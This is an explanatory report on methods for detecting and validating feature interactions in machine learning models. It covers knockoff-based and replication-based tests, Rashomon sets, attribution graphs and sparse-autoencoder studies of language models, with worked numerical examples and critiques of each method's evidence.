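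Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, measured how interactions change during training in seven networks, using six datasets of images, text and three-dimensional shapes. Before training, the networks had mostly medium-order interactions. This is partly because the researchers summed the interactions of each order, and ten features form 252 groups of five but only 45 pairs and one group of ten.

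In the first phase of training, the networks lost most of their medium- and high-order interactions, and their low-order ones grew stronger. In the second phase, they learned interactions of gradually increasing order. Soon after the second phase began, the gap between their errors on training data and on new data widened quickly, which is the usual sign of overfitting. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) derives the two phases mathematically and suggests using them to help decide when to stop training.

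The untrained-network control can show that training didn't produce an interaction, but not that the model lacks it. An interaction that passes the control may still not reflect anything lasting in the data. For example, training produces the high-order interactions that appear in its late stages, but Zhang and colleagues regard them as probably overfitted.

### Dummy features in DIAMOND

To find out whether an interaction comes from the data or from noise, an analyst can add features that are known to be irrelevant and see how often the model appears to combine them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, use this idea in a method called DIAMOND:

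1. For each real feature, generate a "knockoff". This is a dummy feature with the same distribution and the same correlations with the other features, created without looking at the outcome. A knockoff of income is related to debt as income is, but it adds no information about default.
2. Train a model on the real features and the knockoffs together.
3. Score the interaction of every pair, including pairs that contain knockoffs.
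4. Subtract the part of each score that the importance of the two separate features can predict.
5. Rank the pairs and choose a cutoff that keeps the estimated share of false pairs below a target.

A high-ranking pair that contains a knockoff is a known false alarm, so the number of such pairs indicates how many of the real pairs are false. With 30 features there are 435 real pairs, 435 pairs of two knockoffs and 870 mixed pairs. If irrelevant pairs of every kind were equally likely to rank high, ten false real pairs would come with about ten knockoff pairs and 20 mixed ones. DIAMOND therefore estimates the share of false pairs as

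(mixed pairs − knockoff pairs) / real pairs,

counting only pairs above the cutoff. If 40 real pairs, ten mixed pairs and four knockoff pairs are above it, the estimate is 6/40, or 15%.

The fourth step is necessary because many interaction scores are higher when both features are important separately, even if their effects only add. Knockoffs are never important, so pairs containing them would tend to score too low for a fair comparison with two important features. Without this step, the share of false pairs in Chen and colleagues' simulations exceeded their target of 20%.

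With it, DIAMOND met the target for every kind of model tested, though it found fewer true pairs with a convolutional network, which is poorly suited to tables of data. It also met the target with bad knockoffs, made by shuffling each column separately. These tests used ten formulas with planted interactions, each with 30 features, only ten of which affected the outcome.

Results on real data are harder to judge. In three kinds of model trained on records of 442 diabetes patients, DIAMOND found an interaction between body-mass index and triglycerides, a type of blood fat. In a transformer, it instead found interactions between age and sex and between blood pressure and a type of cholesterol. Chen and colleagues cite published studies in support of all three interactions. But studies showing that high body-mass index and high triglycerides are each associated with diabetes are evidence of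 two main effects, not of an interaction.

Chen and colleagues had better evidence in data on gene regulation in fruit flies, where they compared DIAMOND's results with a list of known physical interactions between proteins. The list contained all of the transformer's top five pairs and three of the top five from a simpler network. They explained some of the pairs missing from the list through intermediate proteins. For example, six other proteins link Twist with Zeste. To judge this explanation, we would need to know how many randomly chosen pairs have such links.

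### Replication on separate data in LENS

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, tests whether a second model learns the same interaction from different data:

1. Split the data into three parts. Train a discovery model on the first part and a confirmation model of the same kind on the second.
2. For each pair, make a table of each model's average predictions and remove the main effects, as in the H-squared example, so that only the interaction pattern remains.
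3. Calculate the pattern's strength in the discovery model as the square root of its average squared cell.
4. Multiply the two models' patterns cell by cell and average the products. Dividing by the average squared cell of the discovery pattern gives the share that the confirmation model reproduces.
5. Multiply the strength by this share, and require the result to exceed a minimum.
6. Test each pair against its minimum on rows from the third part, with a single Benjamini–Yekutieli correction over all pairs.

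The fourth step detects when two models agree that features interact strongly but disagree about how. In the interaction table at the start of this report, the extra 40 points were in the cell where x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1. Suppose a confirmation model instead puts them where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 1. Both patterns have a strength of 9.4, but the average product of their cells is −44.4 and the average square is 88.9, so the reproduced share is −0.5.

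Comparing the patterns in the two models excludes most false pairs. When Gao and Sun skipped this step and kept every pair that was strong enough in both models, boosted trees produced false pairs in every run on additive data. LENS, which includes the comparison, produced them in at most one run in ten.

The minimum in the fifth step is the largest of three numbers: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. The 2% rule matters most when no features interact. Without it, the procedure kept an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs for neural networks trained on additive data with 50 features. The two networks had learned the same faint patterns, so the reproduced shares were high even though the patterns hardly affected any prediction.

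### Vehicle age, brand and region

Gao and Sun applied LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine features, which form 36 pairs. They split the data in five ways. The table shows two pairs from one split, with strengths measured on the logarithm of the claim rate.

| | Vehicle age and brand | Vehicle age and region |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in the discovery model | 1 | 5 |
| Strength | 0.151 | 0.060 |
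| Share reproduced | 78% | 3% |
| Reproduced strength | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| Minimum required | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Decision | keep | reject |

Each minimum is a quarter of that pair's strength, because the other two numbers are only 0.010 and 0.012. The third part had about 179,000 rows, so sampling error was tiny and neither decision was close. Across the five splits, the reproduced share ranged from 78% to 106% for age and brand, and from 3% to 21% for age and region.

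Most of the interaction between age and brand comes from new B12 cars. The confirmation model's correction for these cars was +0.70, close to the discovery model's +0.85. In the records themselves, new B12 cars had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and 0.10–0.19 for new cars of other brands.

For age and region, the discovery model had learned a separate correction for new cars in each region, based on a few hundred to a few thousand cars. The confirmation model's corrections were about the same size but mostly did not match the discovery model's. An analyst who kept the five strongest pairs would have included age and region in four of the five splits.

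LENS kept 12 of the 36 pairs on average. Adding these pairs to an additive model improved its predictions 90% as much as adding all 36 did. The LENS pairs closed 45% of the accuracy gap between the additive model and the full model, compared with 28% for the seven strongest pairs.

### Comparing LENS with DIAMOND

Gao and Sun also ran both methods on the ten formulas from DIAMOND's own tests, using boosted trees. The first three rows of the table cover those formulas, and the last row covers data with 50 features and no interactions.

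| | LENS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions above 2% found | 91% | 45% |
| All labelled interactions found | 62% | 31% |
| Share of reported pairs that were false | 0% | 7% |
| Additive data: runs that reported any pair | 10% | 90% |

The 91% and 45% figures cover only the 64 pairs whose interaction is at least 2% of the spread of the formula's values. The formulas have 104 labelled pairs, but most of the other 40 are weak by-products of larger combinations, and two do not interact at all. LENS has the same 2% limit built in, which could make the comparison favour it. LENS still found about twice as many pairs as DIAMOND when Gao and Sun lowered the limit to 1% or counted every labelled pair.

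The formulas had no noise and 20,000 rows of data, which were good conditions for both methods. DIAMOND did much better on a simpler formula with three interacting pairs among 50 features. It found 93% of the interacting pairs, although about one in six of the pairs it reported was false. LENS found all three pairs in every run.

On additive data, nearly all of DIAMOND's false pairs joined two features that each had a main effect. The trees had fitted a little of each feature's curved effect as an interaction between the two. The knockoffs had no effects that could be misfitted this way. The subtraction in DIAMOND's fourth step evidently did not remove all of this false interaction.

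### What replication does not test

A combination that a model learned from noise still affects its predictions. If the insurer used the discovery model, someone with a new car would get a claim rate that included the correction for their region, even though LENS rejected the pair. To find out whether this model treats regions differently for new cars, a regulator should test the model itself by changing the two features, separately and together. LENS's rejection means only that another round of training would probably not produce the same corrections.

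Each LENS model trains on only a third of the data, so the model in use may also contain interactions that neither LENS model has. In the insurance example, LENS kept an average of 6.6 pairs with 20,000 policies per model and 12 with about 184,000.

Two models can also share an artefact of their training method. Suppose the true outcome is 2x₁ + x₂, where each feature is −1 or 1, and the model is a decision tree that can return only three different values. The tree splits the data on x₁, then uses its remaining split on x₂ where x₁ is 1. It returns −2 when x₁ is −1, and otherwise 1 or 3 depending on x₂. The mixed difference is 3 − 1 + 2 − 2 = 2, although the true effects are additive. If the training method builds this tree from every sample, the interaction replicates perfectly. Gao and Sun's 2% rule removes such artefacts when they are small, but this one is too large for it to remove.

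Confirming an interaction with a different kind of model might expose an artefact that models of the same kind share. In the data with noisy copies of two interacting features, boosted trees nearly always reported false pairs involving the copies, while neural networks found only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. Gao and Sun have not tested LENS with two kinds of model. They note that doing so would change the question to whether both kinds find the interaction, and a real interaction that only one kind can learn would fail the test.

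### Models with the same accuracy

Several models often have similar accuracy but may rely on different features. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models on each of 81 datasets. In one case, a feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another, although the two models were nearly identical in accuracy. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) cautions that its breakdown of a model into main effects and interactions holds only for that fitted model.

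One response is to calculate the score for many equally good models and report the range, as Li and colleagues did for age and race in predictions of reoffending. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) also calculates interaction scores across such a set. If the range includes both positive and negative values, the data and the required accuracy do not determine the direction of the interaction, though the direction can still be certain for the particular model a bank uses.

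However, different explanations do not always mean that the models differ. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on wine quality. They kept the 16 house-price models and 27 wine models whose squared error was within 15% of the best. When they compared pairs of these models, SHAP gave the two models different top features in 10–12% of comparisons.

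Spieker and colleagues then changed each of the two top features by a fixed amount. If the explanations reflected a real difference, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. This prediction failed in 76% of the disagreements on houses and 66% on wine, which is close to what random importance scores would give. They conclude that such disagreements often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

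Their test changed one feature at a time, so it could have missed differences in how the models combine features. Running both models on the same four inputs would detect such a difference without relying on SHAP. For the two quadratic formulas at the start of this report, it would show that the models themselves disagree.

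## Testing combinations of features inside the model

Four scores for the loan applicant show how a bank's model responds to income and debt, but different calculations can produce the same scores. Suppose one model has a unit that switches on only when income is low and debt is high, and then adds 2 points of risk. A second model adds 1 point for low income and 1 for high debt, and has a unit that subtracts 1 point when exactly one of these conditions holds. Editing an application can't distinguish the two models, because their scores always match. Switching off the unit in each model can, because the first then adds no points, while the second adds 1 point for each condition that holds.

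| Application | Either model, intact | First model, unit off | Second model, unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low income, low debt | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| High income, high debt | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Low income, high debt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed difference | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit detects the combination, while the second cancels the effect of a single problem. The applicant doesn't need to know this, but an engineer who wants the bank to stop penalizing the combination does. Deleting the unit would remove the penalty in the first model, but in the second it would leave the penalty in place and add a point for other applicants.

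The units of an ordinary network come without labels, so researchers first have to find internal features and work out what each one responds to.

### Wheels, windows and a car

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to read the calculations of an image classifier, InceptionV1, directly from its weights. Each neuron applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier neurons. According to Olah and colleagues, one neuron in the middle layers that responds to cars combines earlier detectors for windows in the upper part of its field of view with detectors for wheels in the lower part.

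This description mixes two kinds of claim. The weights between two neurons form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. A positive weight means activity of the earlier neuron at that position raises the later neuron's input, and anyone with the network's file can check this. The names "wheel" and "window" are separate claims about what the earlier neurons respond to, and the weights can't confirm them, since they would be the same if the "wheel" neuron also responded to clock faces.

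Such double meanings are common. InceptionV1 has another neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

Positive weights from wheels and windows also don't determine whether the two interact. Suppose each adds 1 to the car neuron's input. If the neuron subtracts a constant 1 before applying the ReLU, it returns 0 for neither part, 0 for either alone and 1 for both, so the mixed difference is 1. If it subtracts nothing, it returns 0 for neither, 1 for either alone and 2 for both, so the mixed difference is 0. A diagram of the weights looks the same in both cases. The neuron's other inputs shift the sum just as the constant does, so wheels and windows could interact in one photograph and only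 add in another.

Olah and colleagues tested labels most thoroughly on neurons that respond to curves. They generated images that strongly activate these neurons, examined photographs that also do, and tested the neurons on drawn curves and rotated photographs. They also read the incoming weights, checked which later neurons use the output, and set weights by hand that behaved much like the originals. They concede that a curve neuron could still also respond to something else in rare cases.

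For the car neuron, a four-run test could use images of wheels and windows, each in its expected position, to check the labels and the combination together. If the description is right, placing the wheels above the windows should lower the neuron's response.

In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads its response to cars over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Because networks mix features in this way, later researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. Each feature contributes its direction, multiplied by how active the feature is, to the network's activity. Researchers can study how these features combine once they have found them, but each feature still needs a label.

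### Attribution graphs

A language model alternates between attention steps, which copy information from one token's position to another, and MLP steps, which process the information at each position. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to reproduce the output of the MLP steps from a few active features. They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt, with arrows leading from the prompt's tokens through these features to the predicted next token.

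They build the graph so that each arrow stands for a fixed, linear effect:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record how strongly each attention head, a component that does the copying, reads from each position.
2. Hold these attention patterns fixed, along with the scaling factors that the model uses to normalize its activity.
3. Add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as "error nodes" that the graph does not explain.
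4. Give each arrow the value of the source feature's activity times a fixed weight. The arrows into a feature add up to its input, and the feature is active if this input passes a threshold.

Holding the attention patterns fixed removes a source of interactions between features. What an attention head copies from a position is how strongly it attends to that position, multiplied by the information there. If the attention is fixed, doubling the information doubles the result. When the model runs normally, other features also affect the attention, so both can change. The effects represented by the graph's arrows add because of how the researchers build the graph, so their adding is not evidence that the features' effects add in the original model.

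Within the graph, features can still interact through the thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues show what this requires when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. Suppose a feature reads directly from both numbers, so that its input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. The mixed difference of the input is then zero, which means that

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4).

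If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both push the input past the threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must too. A feature that responds only to sums of 5 therefore cannot arise in one step. The researchers found the intermediate features that this argument implies. One responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it feeds into features for sums ending in 5.

From examples of ordinary text, the researchers at first thought this intermediate feature represented sums ending in 5. They corrected this mistake by plotting its activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but most features in a language model don't have a complete list of inputs to test.

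Interventions on the sum 36 + 59 gave mixed support for a simple explanation. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the answer was 91. The first test alone might have been taken as confirmation. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the particular digits.

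They also compared the graphs with interventions more broadly. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors grew over later layers. In their case studies, they usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where the change had the most effect. They also kept attention patterns fixed, so the tests could not detect a combination of features that works by changing which tokens the model attends to.

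### Pairs of features that direct attention

The graph can leave out the part of the computation that matters. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but does not show why the model read from that position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added an explanation of why attention heads read from the positions they do.

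An attention head scores each position before deciding how strongly to read from it. The score depends on the activity at the reading position, called the query, and at the position to be read, called the key. If SAE features have activities aᵢ at the query and bⱼ at the key, then

score = sum over all pairs of aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ + terms for constants and SAE errors,

where wᵢⱼ comes from the head's weights and the directions of the two features. Removing a query feature and a key feature, separately and together, gives a mixed difference of exactly aᵢbⱼwᵢⱼ, as long as the normalization stays fixed. The interaction in the score can therefore be calculated from the weights, without sampling masks or choosing a baseline for the other features.

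For "Aunt Sally", the important heads gave high scores to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the scores of the 3–10% of heads that mattered most. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of one group of heads and lowered those of another, while "red" and "banana" had the opposite effects. They had expected the model to identify the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

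They tested this on the yellow question by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the query input to these heads, which changed the answer from yes to no. This replaced the colour but kept the banana, so it supplies only two of the four runs needed to test the combination. The answer would also change if the heads treated red as a sign of a wrong answer regardless of the fruit. If the heads instead respond to the match between fruit and colour, replacing the banana's features with a strawberry's should change the answer for red back to yes.

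A high score does not guarantee that a head reads from a position, because another position may score higher. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find feature pairs that matter because they lower another position's score. Their graphs also use SAEs in place of transcoders, so the arrows through MLP steps no longer represent linear effects and may hold only for small changes to the prompt being studied. In a multiple-choice question, they showed that changing "correct answer" features changes the model's choice, but error nodes kept them from tracing how the model arrived at those features.

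### Keeping and removing sixteen features

Attribution graphs follow particular paths through a model. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, asked a more general question in October 2026: if we know what each SAE feature does to the output, can we predict the effect of several by adding? They applied the method of fitting on some masks and testing on others, with internal features in place of words:

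1. Run a language model on a prompt and take its activity at one layer and one token.
2. Select the 16 most active SAE features there.
3. Draw 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets of these features. For each subset, subtract the contributions of the features outside it, leave all other activity unchanged, and run the remaining layers.
4. Fit a surrogate to the output for 256 subsets, and test its predictions on the other 128.

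Keeping all 16 features leaves the original activity unchanged, because the SAE's reconstruction error is kept too. Rebuilding the activity from the selected features alone would have meant testing the model on an approximation.

The experiment covered three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours, giving 18 settings. The behaviours included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. The output was the score of the relevant next token, usually minus the score of an alternative. With only single-feature terms, the surrogate typically left 1.5% to 8.2% of the variation in this output unexplained, depending on the setting.

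To test whether the SAE's choice of features mattered, Ma and colleagues compared its features with random mixtures of the same 16 contributions. The mixtures cover the same space of possible activity and have the same total. For three contributions a, b and c, one such set is (2a + 2b − c)/3, (2a − b + 2c)/3 and (−a + 2b + 2c)/3. These add up to a + b + c, but removing one changes all three original features. The table shows the percentage of variation that single terms left unexplained in five of the settings.

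| Setting | SAE features | Random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, verb agreement | 2.2 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Gemma-3 4B, recalling facts | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-3 4B, identifying an indirect object | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 6.5 | 6.6 |

The SAE features had the lower figure in all 18 settings, although the last two rows are nearly ties. This is good evidence that SAE features usually combine more simply than arbitrary directions do.

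Adding a term for every pair of features further raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual output on the 128 test subsets, from 0.9782 with single-feature terms alone to 0.9959. The correlation rose in every setting. The pair terms also helped in picking the test subset with the highest output. The shortfall in output from picking a worse subset fell from 2.7% of the range of outputs to 0.5%.

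The improvement might have come from extra flexibility, since the surrogate with pairs has 137 coefficients and the simpler one has 17. But when Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms, the predictions were worse than with pairs in all 18 settings. The pair terms did need enough data. With 160 subsets for fitting instead of 256, they improved the ranking in only nine settings.

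### What nearly additive effects imply

Single terms alone gave a ranking correlation of 0.9782 for SAE features, which makes the effects look almost additive. Much of this does not come from the SAE, since single terms also explained between 82% and 98% of the variation for the random mixtures. The high score alone therefore does not show that SAE features are the model's own building blocks. The better evidence for the SAE is its advantage over the mixtures, which is small in some settings.

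The results also depend on the layer. The 18 settings use fairly late layers, after which little computation remains where the features could interact. When Mistral-7B recalled facts, single terms left 27% of the variation unexplained at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24. The random mixtures showed a similar decline with depth in most comparisons.

The effects of small changes are approximately additive in any smooth function. Halving each removed contribution roughly halves the effect of a single feature but cuts the interaction of a pair to about a quarter. The interactions' share of the variation therefore also falls to about a quarter. Consistent with this, the unexplained share fell in eight of the nine settings where Ma and colleagues halved the removals.

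Features with additive effects on the output may themselves result from an interaction. Suppose an SAE has a feature for "not bad", and removing it lowers a sentiment score by the same amount whatever values the other features take. The feature's effect is additive, but the model must already have combined "not" with "bad" to compute it. Effects can therefore be additive after layer 24 even if words interact strongly in earlier layers.

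Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues added features to a model to steer it. They used 16 published features, each from a different layer, that earlier researchers had found to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers to MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from 14 subjects. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions for 1,024 combinations of these features, using half the combinations for fitting and half for testing. Adding pairwise terms to single-feature terms reduced the unexplained variation from 64% to 39% and raised the ranking correlation from 0.5874 to 0.7790.

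Testing these 16 features separately would therefore be a poor guide to the best combination. But the output scale probably accounts for some of the difference from the earlier experiment. Accuracy changes only when one answer option overtakes another, and such thresholds can create interactions, as in the bank's decisions. Pairs did not help in every subject. The ranking correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for law and fell slightly for economics, engineering and mathematics.

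### Composition and co-occurrence

An ordinary SAE reconstructs a model's activity by adding the contributions of its features, so it has no term for a combination. In February 2026, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, illustrated the problem with the word "Starbucks". If an SAE represents the word with a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, the sum might look the same as for a text that happens to mention a star and coffee. PolySAE adds terms for pairs and triples:

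reconstruction = sum of zᵢdᵢ + sum over pairs of zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + terms for triples,

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and dᵢⱼ is an extra direction for the pair, apart from a constant added to every reconstruction. With such a term, "Starbucks" can have a meaning that neither feature has alone.

Starbucks takes its name from Starbuck, the first mate in *Moby-Dick*, not from stars, so the "star" feature may be responding only to the spelling. In the same passage, the ordinary SAE activated a feature associated with "Apple" and "Google". Koromilas and colleagues count this as a failure to capture the composed meaning, though a feature for well-known companies would describe Starbucks quite well.

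The main numerical evidence for PolySAE compares pairs of features in GPT-2. The strength of PolySAE's pair terms had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together, whereas the covariance of features in an ordinary SAE had a correlation of 0.82. The low correlation shows that the pair terms do not just record how often features are active together, but it doesn't show that they represent composed meanings, because random pair terms would also have a correlation near zero. The high correlation is expected, since covariance measures how features vary together.

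Koromilas and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge whether pairs of features matched the concept they were supposed to form. Of 70,000 pairs, 12% scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings measure plausibility. Rating randomly matched pairs in the same way would show how many pairs score that high by chance.

The steering experiment comes closer to testing the model. For 27 concepts, Koromilas and colleagues added two feature directions to GPT-2's activity and checked how highly it ranked a target word as the next token. With the features for "Canada" and "oil", a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline produced "Keystone XL". The target moved up in 230 of 324 cases and down in three, and PolySAE did better than an ordinary SAE for 21 of the 27 concepts. But they added only the two single directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, not the pair direction dᵢⱼ. The experiment therefore shows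 that PolySAE's single features are useful for steering, but it did not test the terms meant to represent composition.

Two further tests would help distinguish composition from co-occurrence. The first would compare sentences about Starbucks with sentences in which a film star drinks coffee. PolySAE's pair term switches on whenever both features are active at the same token, so if it is equally strong in both sets of sentences, it only marks co-occurrence. The second would add directions to the model's activations in four conditions, using "star" alone, "coffee" alone, both together, and both together with the pair direction. If the pair direction represents the composed meaning, adding it should make "Starbucks" much more likely than adding only the two single directions.

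### Discovery scores and the effects of interventions

Researchers often choose which features to test by checking which ones are active when a behaviour occurs. In October 2026, Guo, Li and Chen reported in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this is a poor guide to what happens when someone changes a feature. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that removal changed the model's activity much less. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

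In their larger comparison, Guo and colleagues predicted the effect of removing a feature in four models, using two methods. One was a linear fit of the output to the feature's activity across prompts. The other was the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the model's activity. Where removal had an effect, the gradient gave the correct direction in 91–97% of cases and the linear fit in 17–35%. The linear fit did worse than chance partly because it uses only the feature's activity at the last token. It therefore predicts zero effect for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt, which they counted as wrong.

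Collecting more prompts may not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues prove that we generally cannot determine the effect of a change from records of natural activity in which that change never occurs. If "star" and "coffee" features were always active together and to the same degree, we could not use any statistic computed from the records to predict the effect of removing only one.

The gradient is a better way to choose single features for an intervention, but it cannot find interactions, because it gives each feature a slope and adding up the slopes can only predict effects that add. Its predictions also become unreliable for large changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's highest observed activity, the actual effect usually differed from the predicted effect by more than half the predicted size. Testing a pair for an interaction still requires the four-run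 test, with changes of the size the claim is about.

### Whether an intervention confirms a label

Changing a feature can have the expected effect even if the feature's label is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses a method in which one language model describes an internal state in English and another reconstructs the state from the description. In one experiment, the method's developers edited a description to say that even numbers are penalized instead of rewarded. They reconstructed a state from each version and added the difference between the two states to the original model's activity, and the model's choices changed accordingly. The developers took this as evidence that the description had revealed the model's belief.

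The paper accepts that the state affects the choice but argues that the experiment doesn't show that the state is a belief. The state could instead represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the same intervention would push the choice in the same direction. The paper therefore separates the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that gives it a role. For example, activity on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" helps to identify a state, but the claim that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news is about its role and needs a separate test.

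As an example of a better test, the paper cites an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is stronger evidence because researchers could predict the particular new answer from the feature's label. However, features that directly promote the names of the two capitals would produce the same change. Asking for the state's largest city would distinguish the two explanations, because a feature for California should lead to Los Angeles, while one that promotes the word "Sacramento" should not.

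A label for a combination needs the same care. In both loan models at the start of this section, switching off the unit reduces the mixed difference from 2 to 0. An analyst who had labelled both units "low income with high debt" could take this as confirmation in both models, but the label is wrong for the second, and the analyst could find the error only by looking at the separate scores.
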